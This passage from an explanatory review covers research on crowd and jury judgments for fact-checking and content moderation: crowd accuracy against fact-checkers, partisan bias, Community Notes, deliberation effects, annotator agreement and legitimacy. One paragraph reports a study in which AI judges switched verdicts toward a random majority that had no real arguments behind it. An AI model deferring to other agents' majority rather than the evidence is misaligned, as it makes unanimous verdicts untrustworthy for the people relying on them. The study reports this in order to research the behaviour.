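
Allen and colleagues then built crowds of different sizes from the lay ratings. For each article they drew equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, averaged their ratings and compared the result with the fact-checkers' average. They repeated the draw 1,000 times for each crowd size. When raters saw the publisher, a crowd of eight correlated with the fact-checkers at 0.58, which was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' correlation with one another (0.62). When raters did not see the publisher, it took a crowd of twelve to reach a similar level, at 0.57. A crowd of 22 that saw the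 publisher reached 0.66, significantly higher than the correlation among the fact-checkers.

Crowds could also distinguish true articles from the rest. With 26 raters, the AUC was 0.86 when they saw the publisher and 0.83 when they did not. To turn scores into verdicts, the researchers found the cutoff that worked best on four-fifths of the articles and tested it on the remaining fifth. Crowds of 26 classified 82.6 percent of articles correctly when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74.2 percent when they were split.

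Facebook had a motive to supply easy articles, since strong results would make its crowd program look good. Allen and colleagues couldn't audit the selection, but they ran the same analysis on an older set of headlines that researchers had chosen. Crowds did substantially better on those, so Facebook's set was at least harder than the usual academic material.

### One fact-checker or three

Comparing 0.66 with 0.62 makes the crowd look better than it should, because 0.66 compares the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, while 0.62 compares one fact-checker with another. An average is easier to match because the three fact-checkers' individual quirks partly cancel out.

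As a rough estimate, if every pair of fact-checkers correlates at 0.62, a fourth one of the same quality should correlate with the average of the first three at 0.62/√((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3), or about 0.72. Four journalists also researched the same 207 articles, and their average ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.81. The correlation for a crowd of 22 laypeople is lower than both figures.

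The same arithmetic, applied in reverse, gives a correlation of about 0.57 between the crowd of 22 and a single fact-checker, compared with 0.62 between two fact-checkers. (Allen and colleagues report their own version of this comparison in a supplement.) So 22 people glancing at headlines were probably a little worse than one professional who did the research. That is still impressive, but it is a weaker claim than matching a panel of experts.

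### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, gave crowds a harder task. Each day they picked the most popular article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites, one leaning left, one leaning right and one with no clear slant. About 90 American adults recruited through a survey firm and a group of fact-checkers from major news outlets then judged each full article within 72 hours of publication. The study collected 12,883 lay evaluations of 135 articles.

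*A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) reports that a professional fact-checker agreed with the most common answer of the other professionals 72.8 percent of the time. Crowds that went with their most common answer matched the professionals less than 63 percent of the time, whether the researchers drew members at random or balanced them politically. Crowds made up only of people with high political knowledge reached 64 percent.

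The researchers also fed the crowd's ratings into machine learning models, which can learn to give some answers more weight than others. Most did no better than the simple rules. Two reached 68 percent, one using ratings from 25 ordinary people and the other using ratings from ten politically knowledgeable people. The professional benchmark on that set of articles was 69.4 percent.

Godel and colleagues conclude that neither approach performs as well as professionals. This is clearly right for the simple rules, where the gap is almost ten points. For the two best models the gap is 1.4 points, or about two of the 135 articles, but these were the best of many combinations, so luck probably helped them.

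### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 207 from Facebook, by publishers of very mixed quality | 135 popular ones, all from low-quality sites |
| Age | often months or years | under 72 hours |
| What lay raters saw | headline and opening sentence, sometimes the publisher | full article |
| How the crowd's ratings were combined | average score | most common answer, or a machine learning model |
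| Professional benchmark | one fact-checker against another | one fact-checker against the most common answer of the others |

How closely lay ratings match those of fact-checkers probably depends a lot on the choice of articles. Of Allen and colleagues' 207 articles, 46 came from publishers that a media-rating site scores high or very high for factual reporting, 75 from publishers with a mixed record and 23 from the bottom of the scale. It is easier to tell a sound news report from a hoax than to tell which of two stories on a hoax site is true. Godel and colleagues mention their own preliminary work, in which ordinary people were significantly better at judging mainstream news than news from low-quality sites.

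The age of the stories probably matters too. By the time Allen and colleagues' raters saw a headline, the truth of the story was often well established, and some raters may have remembered how it turned out. A verdict is most useful to a platform while a story is still spreading, so Godel and colleagues' conditions are closer to what a platform needs.

The amount of text can't explain why Godel and colleagues' crowds did worse. Their raters saw full articles, and in experiments on fresh news, *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* found that people judged better with the full article than with the headline and opening alone.

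How ratings are combined also matters. Suppose ten people judge a story, and four call it true, three misleading and three false. The most common answer is "true", although six of the ten have doubts, and an average score would be fairly low. Keeping only the most common answer discards some of the crowd's information, and the machine learning models may have recovered part of it.

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) adds that the two studies' benchmarks differ. Godel and colleagues compared a professional with several others at once, a higher standard than comparing two individuals. Much of the apparent conflict may come from this difference rather than from the crowds.

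### Letting raters look things up

Resnick and colleagues avoided the problem with the benchmark by holding out one journalist and comparing how well a crowd and a panel of other journalists predicted that journalist's ratings. They recruited liberal and conservative crowd workers and had them judge 374 articles in one of three ways. Some only viewed the article, some also searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found, and some didn't search but looked through links that other workers had found.

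Both kinds of research reduced the disagreement between liberals and conservatives. Crowds that searched came closest to the journalists' judgments, and sixteen or more of these workers predicted the held-out journalist's judgment better than a panel of three journalists did. This is the best result for lay raters in any of these studies, and it comes from the fairest comparison. However, the raters had to do much more than glance at a headline.

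Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) seem to contradict it in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In five experiments, people who searched online to check false articles became more likely to believe them. A search for a new hoax may mainly turn up the sites spreading it.

Both findings can be true. *Testing the effect of information* reports that encouraging people to search raised their belief in true news as well as in false or misleading news. If searching raises every score by about the same amount, the order of the articles and the correlation with experts stay the same. This would not change how a platform ranks posts by the crowd's score, but a platform that labels every post below a fixed score would miss more false ones. Resnick and colleagues' raters also had to submit a link, which may have made them search harder than people who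 search for their own satisfaction.

### Partisan raters

A common worry about crowds is that people judge news by whether it suits their side. Allen and colleagues found that Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on nonpolitical articles. People who knew more about politics or scored higher on a test of reflective thinking also agreed with the fact-checkers more, whatever their party.

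A crowd of 26 drawn only from the better-performing half of raters did not do significantly better than a balanced one, because the errors of weaker raters mostly cancel in a crowd that large. Choosing better raters did roughly halve the number needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement with one another.

Resnick and colleagues model a rating as the article's true quality, plus an offset shared by the rater's group, plus noise specific to the rater. Larger crowds average away the noise but not the offsets. If a story deserves a 3 out of 7, and Democrats rate it half a point too low and Republicans half a point too high, the offsets cancel in a balanced crowd. If Republicans instead rate it a point and a half too high, the average is 3.5, and adding more raters won't correct it.

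How far these opposing biases cancel out therefore has to be measured. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research and is optimistic. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, the review found that crowds of about 20 can come close to professionals, and that Democrats and Republicans each flag the other side's content more, so their biases largely offset one another in a balanced crowd. Three of the review's four authors also ran the 2021 experiment with Facebook's articles, so the review is not independent confirmation of that experiment.

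These studies also can't establish which raters are unbiased. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70 percent of Republicans, and half of all Americans, thought fact-checkers were biased. If fact-checkers do lean left, that alone would make Democrats agree with them more, and a politically balanced crowd may be more accurate than the fact-checkers it is scored against. The researchers chose not to pay lay raters for matching the fact-checkers because that would have exposed the crowd to the same charge of bias.

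Allen and colleagues also note that American parties are roughly equal in size, and that in other countries a majority could use crowd ratings to rate falsehoods about an ethnic minority as true.

### Volunteers who choose their own posts

In these experiments, the researchers chose which articles each person rated. Community Notes contributors on X choose for themselves, so the people judging a post can come mostly from one political side even when both sides have equal numbers of contributors overall. For example, a senator's post might attract 40 of her opponents and five of her supporters.

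Mohammadi and colleagues cite research finding that a contributor's party often predicted their judgments better than the content did, and that people rated opponents' posts and notes more harshly. The bridging formula is meant to correct for this. But Mohammadi and colleagues also cite Martel and others (2025), who found that politically motivated people flagged twice as many posts as others, with no notable loss of quality. Partisans may be better at finding dubious posts than at judging them fairly.

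Volunteers also tend to write notes on topics that are easier to check, according to evidence cited in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that raters' reluctance to put in effort could undermine Community Notes. A volunteer system's good record on the posts it covers therefore may not extend to the posts it skips.

Direct comparisons with professionals are fairly favorable to lay raters. Saeed and colleagues (2022) compared Birdwatch contributors with expert fact-checkers, and Mohammadi and colleagues take the study as evidence of substantial agreement. *The Laziness of the Crowd* summarizes the same study more cautiously, saying that contributors matched experts' accuracy in some settings, but that they used inconsistent sources and in other settings produced nothing a platform could act on.

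However, agreement on the posts that both groups rated can be misleading, because neither group judges a random sample. Mohammadi and colleagues report that contributors tend to choose posts by users with large followings, while experts more often check less influential accounts, so the overlap is small. Both groups also concentrate on claims that look false. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to verify. In 27.3 percent of the Community Notes on those posts, contributors judged the post not misleading. Of the 118,112 claims that 39 professional organizations checked between 1995 and 2025, only 8.0 percent were rated true. Grok, which answers whatever users ask, rated 51.4 percent of the posts true.

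If a contributor and a fact-checker with those habits judged the same posts without looking at the evidence, they would both say "false" on 67 percent of them and both say "true" on 2 percent, so they would agree 69 percent of the time by chance. A high agreement rate between notes and fact-checks therefore means little until researchers correct for chance agreement, as kappa does.

Lay raters and professional fact-checkers are not independent either, because some Community Notes contributors rely on fact-checks. Borenstein and colleagues (*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, 2025) used language models to sort a large set of notes by topic and source. They found that notes cite fact-checkers up to five times more often than earlier work had reported. About one note in twenty does so explicitly, and notes on posts tied to a wider false narrative are twice as likely to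 do so. Maldita.es (*Faster, trusted, and more useful*, 2025) studied the 1,175,837 notes available from 2024 and reports that many contributors treat fact-checks as the best source they can offer. Maldita.es is itself a fact-checking organization and has an interest in that conclusion, but Borenstein and colleagues' findings are consistent with it.

So when a note agrees with a professional fact-check, the contributor may simply have read the fact-check. This matters for Meta's plan to end its fact-checking program in Latin America as it introduces notes there, because agreement measured while professionals were publishing is poor evidence of how well volunteers would do without them. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* said that community systems could support their work but not replace it. Fact-checkers could be expected to say this, but the citation data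 give their view some support.

Contributors can also write accurate notes that readers never see, because the bridging formula can keep a true note hidden. A report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, found that X never showed 74 percent of the accurate notes about the 2024 American presidential election. Lucas Graves, a journalism professor who studies fact-checking, told Poynter (2025) that many notes based on professional fact-checks stay hidden for this reason.

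### When the experts disagree

Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers discussed their first 20 articles together, and the researchers concluded that the fact-checkers disagreed because of their reasoning, not carelessness. Other professionals differ by similar amounts. The researchers cite a correlation of 0.66 between the scores of FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, two leading American fact-checking groups, and one as low as 0.47 in another comparison.

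Some of this disagreement arises because one fact-checker found evidence that another missed. More experts or more time would reduce it, and in these cases a crowd that doesn't match a large expert panel is less accurate. But fact-checkers can also disagree when they know all the same facts. Suppose a headline says that burglaries in a town rose 40 percent, and the number went from ten to fourteen. One fact-checker calls it true and another calls it misleading because they disagree about what a headline should tell its readers. Averaging their scores gives a middle value that neither would defend, and it is unclear what rating from a crowd would be correct.

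Fact-checkers agreed with one another less on political articles (0.56) than on the others (0.69), while the crowd agreed with them equally well on both. Allen and colleagues correctly conclude that crowds perform particularly well on political news relative to the professional benchmark, but this is because the fact-checkers agreed less, not because the crowd did better. A crowd can therefore match experts on a topic because the experts are less reliable on it.

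Separate figures for unanimous and contested articles are more informative than any overall figure. On the contested half, a crowd that departs from the majority verdict may only be siding with the dissenting fact-checker, so part of the 25.8 percent shortfall isn't error. That explanation is much weaker for the unanimous half, where the crowd still got about one article in six wrong. A platform could reasonably use such ratings to move doubtful stories down the feed, as Allen and colleagues recommend, but removing posts on the same evidence would be riskier.

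Allen and colleagues also warn against treating one fact-checker's ratings as the truth when training a machine learning model, as developers often do. Professionals often disagree, so such a model would learn one person's judgment, including the parts another fact-checker would reject.

### Questions with no benchmark

Moderation usually involves more than deciding whether a claim is true. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) asked lay raters about misinformation and harm, and then what platforms should do "in your personal opinion": tell users that the item may be misleading, show it to fewer people, or remove it. A fact-checker's training helps in judging misinformation and, to some extent, harm, but it gives no special authority on what platforms should do. Two people can agree that a story about a vaccine is false and likely to hurt someone, but disagree about removing it because one puts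 more weight on free expression.

Researchers could also ask experts the last question and correlate the answers, but a low correlation would show that the two groups want different things, not that lay people had made a mistake. The same is true of comparing lay raters with ethicists on the chatbot's advice to the woman whose father has dementia.

Researchers can still measure repeatability by giving the same cases to a second panel drawn in the same way. Suppose 60 percent of users would remove a certain comment, and panels of seven decide by majority vote without discussion. A panel votes for removal 71 percent of the time, and two panels reach the same verdict only 59 percent of the time, little better than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Two panels of 25 agree 74 percent of the time. If 90 percent of users would remove the comment, even panels of seven almost always agree.

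Platforms have good reason to want repeatable verdicts, because whether an author loses a post shouldn't depend on who happens to be on the panel. But any large enough panel will give repeatable verdicts. If 60 percent of users would remove a comment, a panel of a thousand would vote to remove it nearly every time, even if that 60 percent were acting on prejudice.

When jurors are divided on a question, the vote count is often more useful than the verdict. Two panels of 25 that reach opposite verdicts may have voted 14 to 11 and 12 to 13, which is nearly the same result. A platform that records only "remove" or "keep" will see a contradiction. If it records the votes, it will see that users are almost evenly divided and can choose a milder measure, such as a warning label.

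## Does discussion improve verdicts on borderline posts?

The panels of seven and 25 in those last calculations voted without talking, but supporters of user juries think discussion is much of a jury's value. In the case of the "greedy pig" comment, perhaps only one juror noticed that the friend replied with a laughing face, and in a silent vote she can't tell the others. A juror from a minority may be the only one who recognizes a coded slur, and discussion lets her explain it to the others.

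Opponents of free discussion reply that two juries drawn from the same users could reach opposite verdicts because of who happened to speak first.

### Agreement inside a jury, agreement between juries and better verdicts

Studies often report that people agree more after discussion. This can mean that the members of one jury agree with each other or that separate juries reach the same verdict, but neither kind of agreement guarantees a better verdict.

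Suppose 60 percent of users would remove the "greedy pig" comment on first reading, and a platform draws random juries of seven that decide by majority. The table compares a silent vote with two extreme kinds of discussion. In one, every juror adopts the first speaker's view. In the other, the 40 percent of users who would keep the comment have all noticed the laughing face, and any one of them can convince the other jurors by pointing it out.

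| | Silent vote | All follow the first speaker | One juror's evidence convinces all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two members of a jury end up agreeing | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that two juries reach the same verdict | 59% | 52% | 95% |
| Chance that a jury removes the comment | 71% | 60% | 3% |

When all the jurors follow the first speaker, agreement within each jury rises to 100 percent, but agreement between juries falls from 59 to 52 percent. The verdict then reflects only one person's view, which is a less reliable guide to what users think than the majority view of seven people.

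If the comment really is a joke, sharing the evidence in discussion raises the chance of a correct verdict from 29 to 97 percent. But if the friend laughed only to hide her distress, the same discussion leads 97 percent of juries to the wrong verdict, and different juries almost always agree with one another.

Discussion can also persuade the minority to join the majority, which makes a jury unanimous without changing a verdict decided by majority vote.

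### The argument against free discussion

Hedden argues in *Should Juries Deliberate?* that courtroom juries should not deliberate freely. His theoretical argument starts from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority verdict becomes more reliable as the jury grows. When each juror is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of seven is right 71 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85 percent. Jurors who influence one another are no longer independent, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In the extreme case, where all seven jurors follow one of them, the jury is no more reliable than that juror alone.

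Hedden concedes that the theorem does not show that silent juries do better. Discussion makes jurors' votes less independent, but it might improve each juror's judgment by more than enough to make up for that. In this example, a jury that always ended up with one shared opinion would have to be right more than 71 percent of the time to beat the silent vote. Whether discussion helps that much is an empirical question, and Hedden thinks most of the evidence is discouraging.

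One danger of discussion is a cascade, in which people reasonably follow those who spoke before them. In an experiment that Hedden describes, an urn held either two red balls and one white or two white and one red. Each person privately drew a ball, put it back and announced a guess about the urn. If the first two people guess the mostly red urn, the third should do the same even after drawing a white ball, because the two guesses are stronger evidence than the one ball. Everyone after that is in the same position. If people go with their own ball when the evidence is evenly balanced, a long line of people will settle on the wrong urn about one time in five.

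The participants announced only their guesses. If they had also announced the colors they drew, later participants could have counted the draws of each color and would rarely have guessed wrong. A jury that starts with a show of hands is therefore at more risk of a cascade than one whose members first say what they noticed in the thread.

Social pressure is harder to avoid. Hedden cites a study by Waters and Hans (2009) of about 3,500 jurors in four large American city courts that required unanimity. In 38 percent of juries, at least one member would privately have decided against the jury's overall verdict, and in 54 percent at least one disagreed with the jury's final vote on some charge. Hedden admits that some of these jurors may have given in just to go home. Pressure probably matters less where a majority is enough, because the majority doesn't need the last dissenter's vote.

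Hedden also reports that men and people of higher social status speak more on juries and are more likely to become foreman. Online, pseudonyms could reduce this imbalance by hiding jurors' gender and status, but confident writers would still have an advantage. Unequal participation is a serious problem for the claim that discussion brings out minority concerns, because the jurors who know most about a slur may speak least.

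Hedden does accept that jurors remember the evidence slightly better after discussing it, but they also become more confident whether or not they are right. He also mentions research by Sommers (2006), in which racially mixed juries exchanged a wider range of information than uniform ones, and their white members made fewer errors. All the juries in that research deliberated, so it is better evidence for mixed juries than for discussion.

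Real jurors seem to influence one another. *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (2017) fits statistical models to jury records from several American states and reports significant correlations between jurors' decisions.

Hedden prefers methods that limit jurors' influence on one another, such as plain voting, averaging jurors' estimates of the probability of guilt, or the Delphi method. In the Delphi method, people usually give anonymous judgments, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. He also mentions a proposal by the biologist Richard Dawkins to have two juries deliberate separately and convict only if both find the defendant guilty. A platform could do the same before removing a post, but it would need twice as many jurors.

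### Mock juries and group polarization

The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), used more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Jurors read summaries of civil trials and decided whether to award punitive damages and how much. These damages punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. Jurors gave their own judgments first and then deliberated.

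Discussion pushed the dollar awards up. According to Hedden, 27 percent of the juries awarded at least the highest amount any member had wanted beforehand. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a larger award tend to be more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. Awards were also less predictable than the average or median of what jurors had wanted before discussion.

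When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be on a fixed scale, discussion instead raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones. This is group polarization, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned. It can widen the gap between juries. Two juries that start with average toxicity scores of 4 and 6 out of 10 might finish at 3 and 7.

The fixed scale is probably the better comparison for moderation, since jurors usually choose among a few penalties. The dollar result would matter more if a platform let jurors set the length of a suspension in days, which, like a dollar award, has no natural upper limit.

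Discussion does not always polarize groups. In an experiment that Damon Centola of the University of Pennsylvania describes in Scientific American, all-Democrat and all-Republican groups discussed immigration, gun control and unemployment and revised their opinions over several rounds. Both became more moderate and moved towards the other party's views. Participants did not have to agree on a verdict, which may have reduced the pressure to side with the majority.

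The evidence on bias is mixed too. Hedden cites research suggesting that juries amplify the bias from misleading pretrial publicity. Yet according to JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, another study found that reading online comments strongly biased individual verdicts and that the effect disappeared once jurors deliberated. Both could be true if discussion corrects a bias that few jurors hold and strengthens one that most share. Jurors may well share a bias when they judge a post that has already attracted thousands of angry replies.

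Courtroom research might not apply to juries that meet online, but one comparison suggests it may. The ABA Journal's *Jurors are as attentive, engaged during online proceedings as those in courtroom* reports that researchers compared 24 mock juries that met in person with 30 that deliberated online, and results were nearly identical on most measures. With only 54 juries, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

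### The same jury, twice

A platform also needs a jury to treat similar cases alike. This is hard to test by giving the same jury two similar cases, because its members may remember their first verdict and feel bound to repeat it. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the jurors' pseudonyms, so each juror seemed to be joining a new group when the same group was in fact reconvening to judge a parallel scenario.

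According to JD Supra, the study had 1,403 participants in 259 trials, and jurors discussed the scenarios by text. Juries that deliberated were consistent about 63 percent of the time. The researchers also formed "nominal groups" by combining the verdicts of people who had decided alone. Those groups were consistent only about 46 percent of the time, no better than chance for a yes-or-no verdict. Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that juries were as consistent as individuals, although they had expected social influence to make juries less consistent.

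When opinion is evenly divided, combining votes can make verdicts less consistent, because the majority depends on a few voters who may change their minds. If people are split 50–50 and each independently repeats their verdict 63 percent of the time, a majority of three will repeat its verdict only 60 percent of the time, and a very large panel about 58 percent. This explains part of the observed drop in consistency to 46 percent.

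Hu and colleagues attribute the deliberating juries' consistency partly to group polarization, because consensus developed as the initial majority hardened its position. But under majority rule, a hardened majority gives the same verdict it would have given anyway, so hardening within a single discussion can't explain why these juries were more consistent than the nominal groups. Perhaps jurors won over in the first discussion kept their new opinions in the second, even though they thought they were meeting new people. If so, a platform that draws six new users for every case would get little of this benefit.

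The study compared each jury only with itself. If one jury always removes insults between friends and another always keeps them, both are consistent, but whether such a post stays up depends on which jury gets the case. Only 63 percent of juries gave the same verdict on a parallel case, though some of the others may have had good reason to change theirs, because parallel cases are not identical.

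### When annotators settle their differences

People who label toxic posts for researchers often work like very small juries. They judge the posts independently, measure how much they agree, and then discuss the ones they disagree on.

In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), annotators judged whether sentences from reviews of scientific papers were toxic. The two who agreed most then labeled another 300 sentences. Discussion raised their kappa from 0.60 to 0.92, which means that it settled about four in five of their disputes. These disputes were probably easier to settle because the pair had been chosen for their agreement.

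The annotators spent much of their discussion on how to tell an assertive tone from emotive language. They decided that a word was assertive, and not toxic, if it fell outside their list of emotive categories and removing it would weaken the criticism. This rule is sensible, but another pair could have chosen a different one and agreed with each other just as well. The higher kappa shows that the two annotators had come to share a standard. Researchers would need a separate test of toxicity to know whether that standard was better.

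Recent studies still use discussion to settle labels. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), three annotators labeled posts from communities hostile to AI. Their kappa for toxicity on posts from polarized communities was 0.69 before they discussed the remaining disagreements. The study used the labels they settled on as the benchmark for testing automated detectors, so it could not show whether discussion had led them to a wrong answer.

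In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), two annotators both reviewed 200 conversations from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and discussed their disagreements. They then split the other 1,674 between them and worked alone, which assumes that what they learned from the shared cases carried over to the rest. They could also see an AI model's verdict and explanation for each conversation, which may have increased their agreement.

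Discussion doesn't resolve every dispute. For *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators reviewed the majority's label for each speech sample and could flag any they disagreed with. Whoever flagged a sample explained why, and the annotators for that language then discussed it. They usually reached agreement, and they recorded "No consensus" when they couldn't. They used a separate label, "Cannot say", when everyone agreed that the answer depended on something missing from the recording, such as who was speaking.

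Moderation also needs to separate disagreement caused by missing context from disagreement about what to allow. Discussion cannot supply the missing history between two friends, but it might at least clarify jurors' reasons when they know the history and still disagree about whether friends may insult each other.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried to measure ambiguity and disagreement separately. Each rater marked a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that the rater finds the item ambiguous. Ranges that overlap less than chance would predict suggest that raters disagree.

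On a scale from 0 to 1, one rater might mark 0.2 to 0.4 and another 0.3 to 0.5, so half of each range overlaps the other. Chen and Zhang's formula subtracts the overlap expected by chance, which is a fifth for ranges of this width, so the agreement score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the second rater had marked 0.6 to 0.8, the ranges wouldn't overlap and the score would be −0.2. Ambiguity is the same in both cases because the ranges are equally wide, but disagreement is greater in the second.

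The items were 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and 50 word pairs to rate for similarity. Small groups of paid workers discussed disputed items online and wrote a guideline to prevent similar disputes, rather than giving a verdict. The researchers added the guideline to the instructions for later raters. In one discussion, a participant called the comment "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." slightly toxic.

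The guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2 percent on the most disputed tenth of the comments and by 22.2 percent on the most disputed tenth of the word pairs. This is evidence that one group's discussion can help other people agree, which matters more to a platform than agreement within a jury. But the result for comments rests on only five of the 50. Items with extreme scores also tend to score less extremely when measured again, so part of the reduction may not come from the guidelines.

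Supplying missing context, such as the comment a user was replying to, reduced ambiguity by 25.7 percent on the most ambiguous comments. But adding context to every comment raised disagreement by 3.54 percent on average, perhaps because raters who understood a comment better were surer of their own view and less willing to accept a range that overlapped with other people's. Chen and Zhang also cite earlier research in which discussion failed to settle disputes when context was ambiguous or missing.

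Annotators don't have to resolve every dispute. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) separates methods that remove disagreement from those that keep it as useful information. When raters agree on the facts of a post but not on what to tolerate, keeping the disagreement seems more honest. A platform could record jurors' votes both before and after the discussion, so that a unanimous result doesn't hide an initial split of four to three.

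### Agreement without persuasion

The largest gain in agreement came from an experiment in which people hardly talked. Reissman's *Working in Groups Can Help Republicans and Democrats Agree* describes how Douglas Guilbeault and Damon Centola asked 620 people with experience as content moderators to classify controversial images, such as scenes of bullying or terrorism. Some worked alone and others played a game in networks of 50. In each round, one player saw three images and had thirty seconds to tag the highlighted one with a type of violation or "Do Not Remove". A partner who saw the tag then guessed which image it described. Both won money if the guess was right and lost money if it was wrong. Players changed partners each round.

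One experiment tested a theory that separate networks of people will settle on similar classifications because interaction filters out individual quirks. People who worked alone reached only 38 percent agreement on which images should stay up, while agreement in the eight networks was nearly perfect. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was also 23 percentage points smaller in the networks. If the theory holds for moderation, large networks would solve the problem of juries diverging. People in the networks also reported less stress, which matters because jury service can be distressing.

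However, the payments rewarded players for using the tag their partner expected. A player who thought all three images were harmless still had to help the partner pick one out, and "Do Not Remove" would have been a poor clue. So players could have agreed on how to use the tags without agreeing on which images deserved removal. Centola says the findings show that interaction can improve accuracy as well as agreement, but Reissman reports results only on agreement.

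*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) used panels of AI judges to test more directly whether judges change their verdicts because of others' arguments or because of how many others disagree. Judges on the same panel largely stopped disagreeing after one round of seeing one another's verdicts. To find out why, the researchers replaced the other judges' opinions with randomly drawn verdicts and template justifications that had no real content. Excluding ties, 410 of the 458 changes of verdict (89.5 percent) moved towards the random majority. Since the justifications contained no arguments, the judges had followed the majority.

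People may do better than these models, particularly when a fellow juror points to something real in the thread. The result matters for platforms that replace a jury with several AI models, because a unanimous verdict could reflect one early error. A platform could run a similar test on human jurors by showing some of them invented votes before the discussion and counting how many switch sides.

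## Do people accept the verdicts of lay juries?

A jury can reach a sensible verdict after careful discussion and still fail if users think six strangers should not have decided. Jury supporters expect people to accept a verdict from their peers more readily than one from a company or its experts. Fan and Zhang's participants preferred juries to current practice, but they were rating juries they had sat on. In two American survey experiments, respondents who had not sat on the juries preferred experts to an ordinary jury. The larger experiment suggests that a well-designed jury can close most of the gap.

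### Four deciders, nine posts

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, by Christina Pan and colleagues, surveyed 93 US Facebook users recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers collected 58 real Facebook posts that might break the platform's rules on hate speech, incitement to violence or misinformation. They asked 56 other people whether each post should be removed, and picked nine posts on which those people disagreed.

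The posts were real, but the researchers invented the decisions and told participants so only at the end. Each participant saw four posts, each with a randomly chosen verdict (removed or left up) attributed to a different decision-maker. The decision-makers were a contractor trained by Facebook, an algorithm built by Facebook's engineers, a jury of six randomly selected users trained in the rules, and a panel of six experts in content moderation, human rights and digital rights. The jury and the panel had each supposedly deliberated by video and reached a unanimous decision.

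After each verdict, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5. The statements covered whether they were satisfied with how the decision-maker had handled the case, whether it could be trusted, whether it could be fair and impartial, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should be the authority on such decisions. The ratings add up to a score from 5 to 25. Political scientists use similar questions to measure support for high courts.

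The first column of figures below gives each decision-maker's estimated score relative to the average of all four. The contractor's figure follows from the other three. The other columns show how many participants named each decision-maker when asked to compare them directly.

| | Score against average | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
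| Expert panel | +1.14 | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Paid contractor | +0.09 | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| User jury | −0.55 | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Algorithm | −0.68 | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |

The expert panel scored significantly higher than the jury (by 1.68 points) and the algorithm (by 1.81). Its lead over the contractor was not statistically significant, although a Stanford HAI policy brief on the study lists contractors among the processes that experts beat.

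The comparison with contractors matters more for jury supporters, because a jury would often replace paid reviewers. The jury scored 0.66 points lower than the contractor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when participants compared all four options directly, twice as many named the jury most trustworthy as named the contractor. With 93 participants, it is hard to conclude more than that juries had no clear advantage over current practice.

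The participants' explanations suggest why. Many liked the idea of a group deciding, and 42 percent said in some form that groups can be more trustworthy or impartial than individuals. But 30 percent worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 percent thought jurors would not be vetted rigorously enough. Supporters see random selection as a protection against bias, but one participant saw it as a way to get "just about anybody". Few people gave independence from Facebook as a reason for trusting either the jury or the experts.

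### Agreeing with the verdict

Before seeing each verdict, participants said how strongly they thought the post should stay up or come down, so Pan and colleagues could measure how well the verdict matched what each person wanted. The researchers assigned the verdicts at random, so trust in the decision-maker could not have caused the match.

Moving from the worst match to the best raised the score by about 7.4 points out of a possible 20, roughly four times the gap between the expert panel and the algorithm. The expert panel started from a higher score, but people who disliked its verdict marked it down about as much as the others.

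Part of this result comes from the scale itself, because one of its questions asks about satisfaction, and someone who wanted a post removed is unlikely to be satisfied with a decision to keep it. That question accounts for about a third of the effect. On the other four questions, agreement with the decision still adds about 4.9 points out of 16, while the largest gap between decision-makers is 1.7 points. So people judge an institution largely by whether they like its latest decision.

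Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) also argue, in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance of their policies through better procedures, because acceptance depends mainly on whether people like the outcome. In the two survey experiments of *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, people who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than those who did not.

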